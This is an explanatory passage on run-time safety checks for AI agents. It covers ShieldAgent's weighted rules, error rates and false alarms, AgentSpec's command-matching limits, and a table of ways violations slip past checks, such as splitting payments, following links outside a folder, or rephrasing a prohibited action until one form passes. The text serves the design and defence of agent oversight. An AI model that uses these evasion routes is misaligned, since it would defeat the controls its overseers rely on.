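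Chen and colleagues weight the extracted rules because some are wrong, and enforcing all of them absolutely would cause many false alarms. But the weights work like penalties, so an action can break one rule if the others it satisfies have enough weight. A designer who never wants carts to cross should enforce that rule separately.

On a benchmark of web agents under attack, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of violated rules and had a false positive rate of 4.8%. Where violations are rare, most alarms could be false even at these rates. If the rates applied to individual actions, and one action in 1,000 broke a rule, then 100,000 actions would include 100 violations. ShieldAgent would catch about 90 of them and raise about 4,800 false alarms, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false.

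The missed violations matter too. If an agent proposed a prohibited action in ten different forms and the system's errors were independent, at least one would get through 65% of the time. If the errors weren't independent, the agent might find one form that always worked.

### Exact facts and judgements

How much a run-time rule can guarantee depends on what it has to check. Some rules check exact facts, such as the amount of a payment, while others require judgement, such as whether a message reveals private information.

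| Prohibition | What the check uses | How a violation could get through |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above $500 | The amount in the tool call | The agent splits one payment into several |
| No changes outside the orders folder | The location of the file | A link inside the folder leads to a file elsewhere |
| No cart across the work zone | The route and a map | The map is out of date |
| No private information in messages | A learned model's verdict | The model doesn't recognise an unusual description |
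| No dangerous advice | A learned model's verdict | The topic is missing from its training data |

The first three checks don't depend on any learned estimate, so a persuasive explanation from the agent can't change their results. Designers can also correct the listed failures by keeping a running total of payments, finding where each link leads and updating the map. The last two checks will always have some error rate, which designers have to measure.

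A rule that checks for something exact can still miss part of what it is meant to prohibit. One AgentSpec check searches code for commands such as "rm" to detect file deletion, but programs can delete files in many other ways. A rule about untrusted websites has a similar limit. It compares addresses with an approved list and searches for code that passes the content on, but it examines only the program's text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program could make the check more accurate.

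Designers can often replace a judgement with an exact restriction on the tool. The warehouse could give the assistant a payment tool that accepts only approved suppliers and has a fixed daily limit, instead of using a learned model to judge whether each payment looks suspicious. It could also stop the assistant from sending carts across the work zone by removing the crossing from the routes that the dispatch tool accepts. This works like an action mask, blocking the crossing however the assistant words its request.
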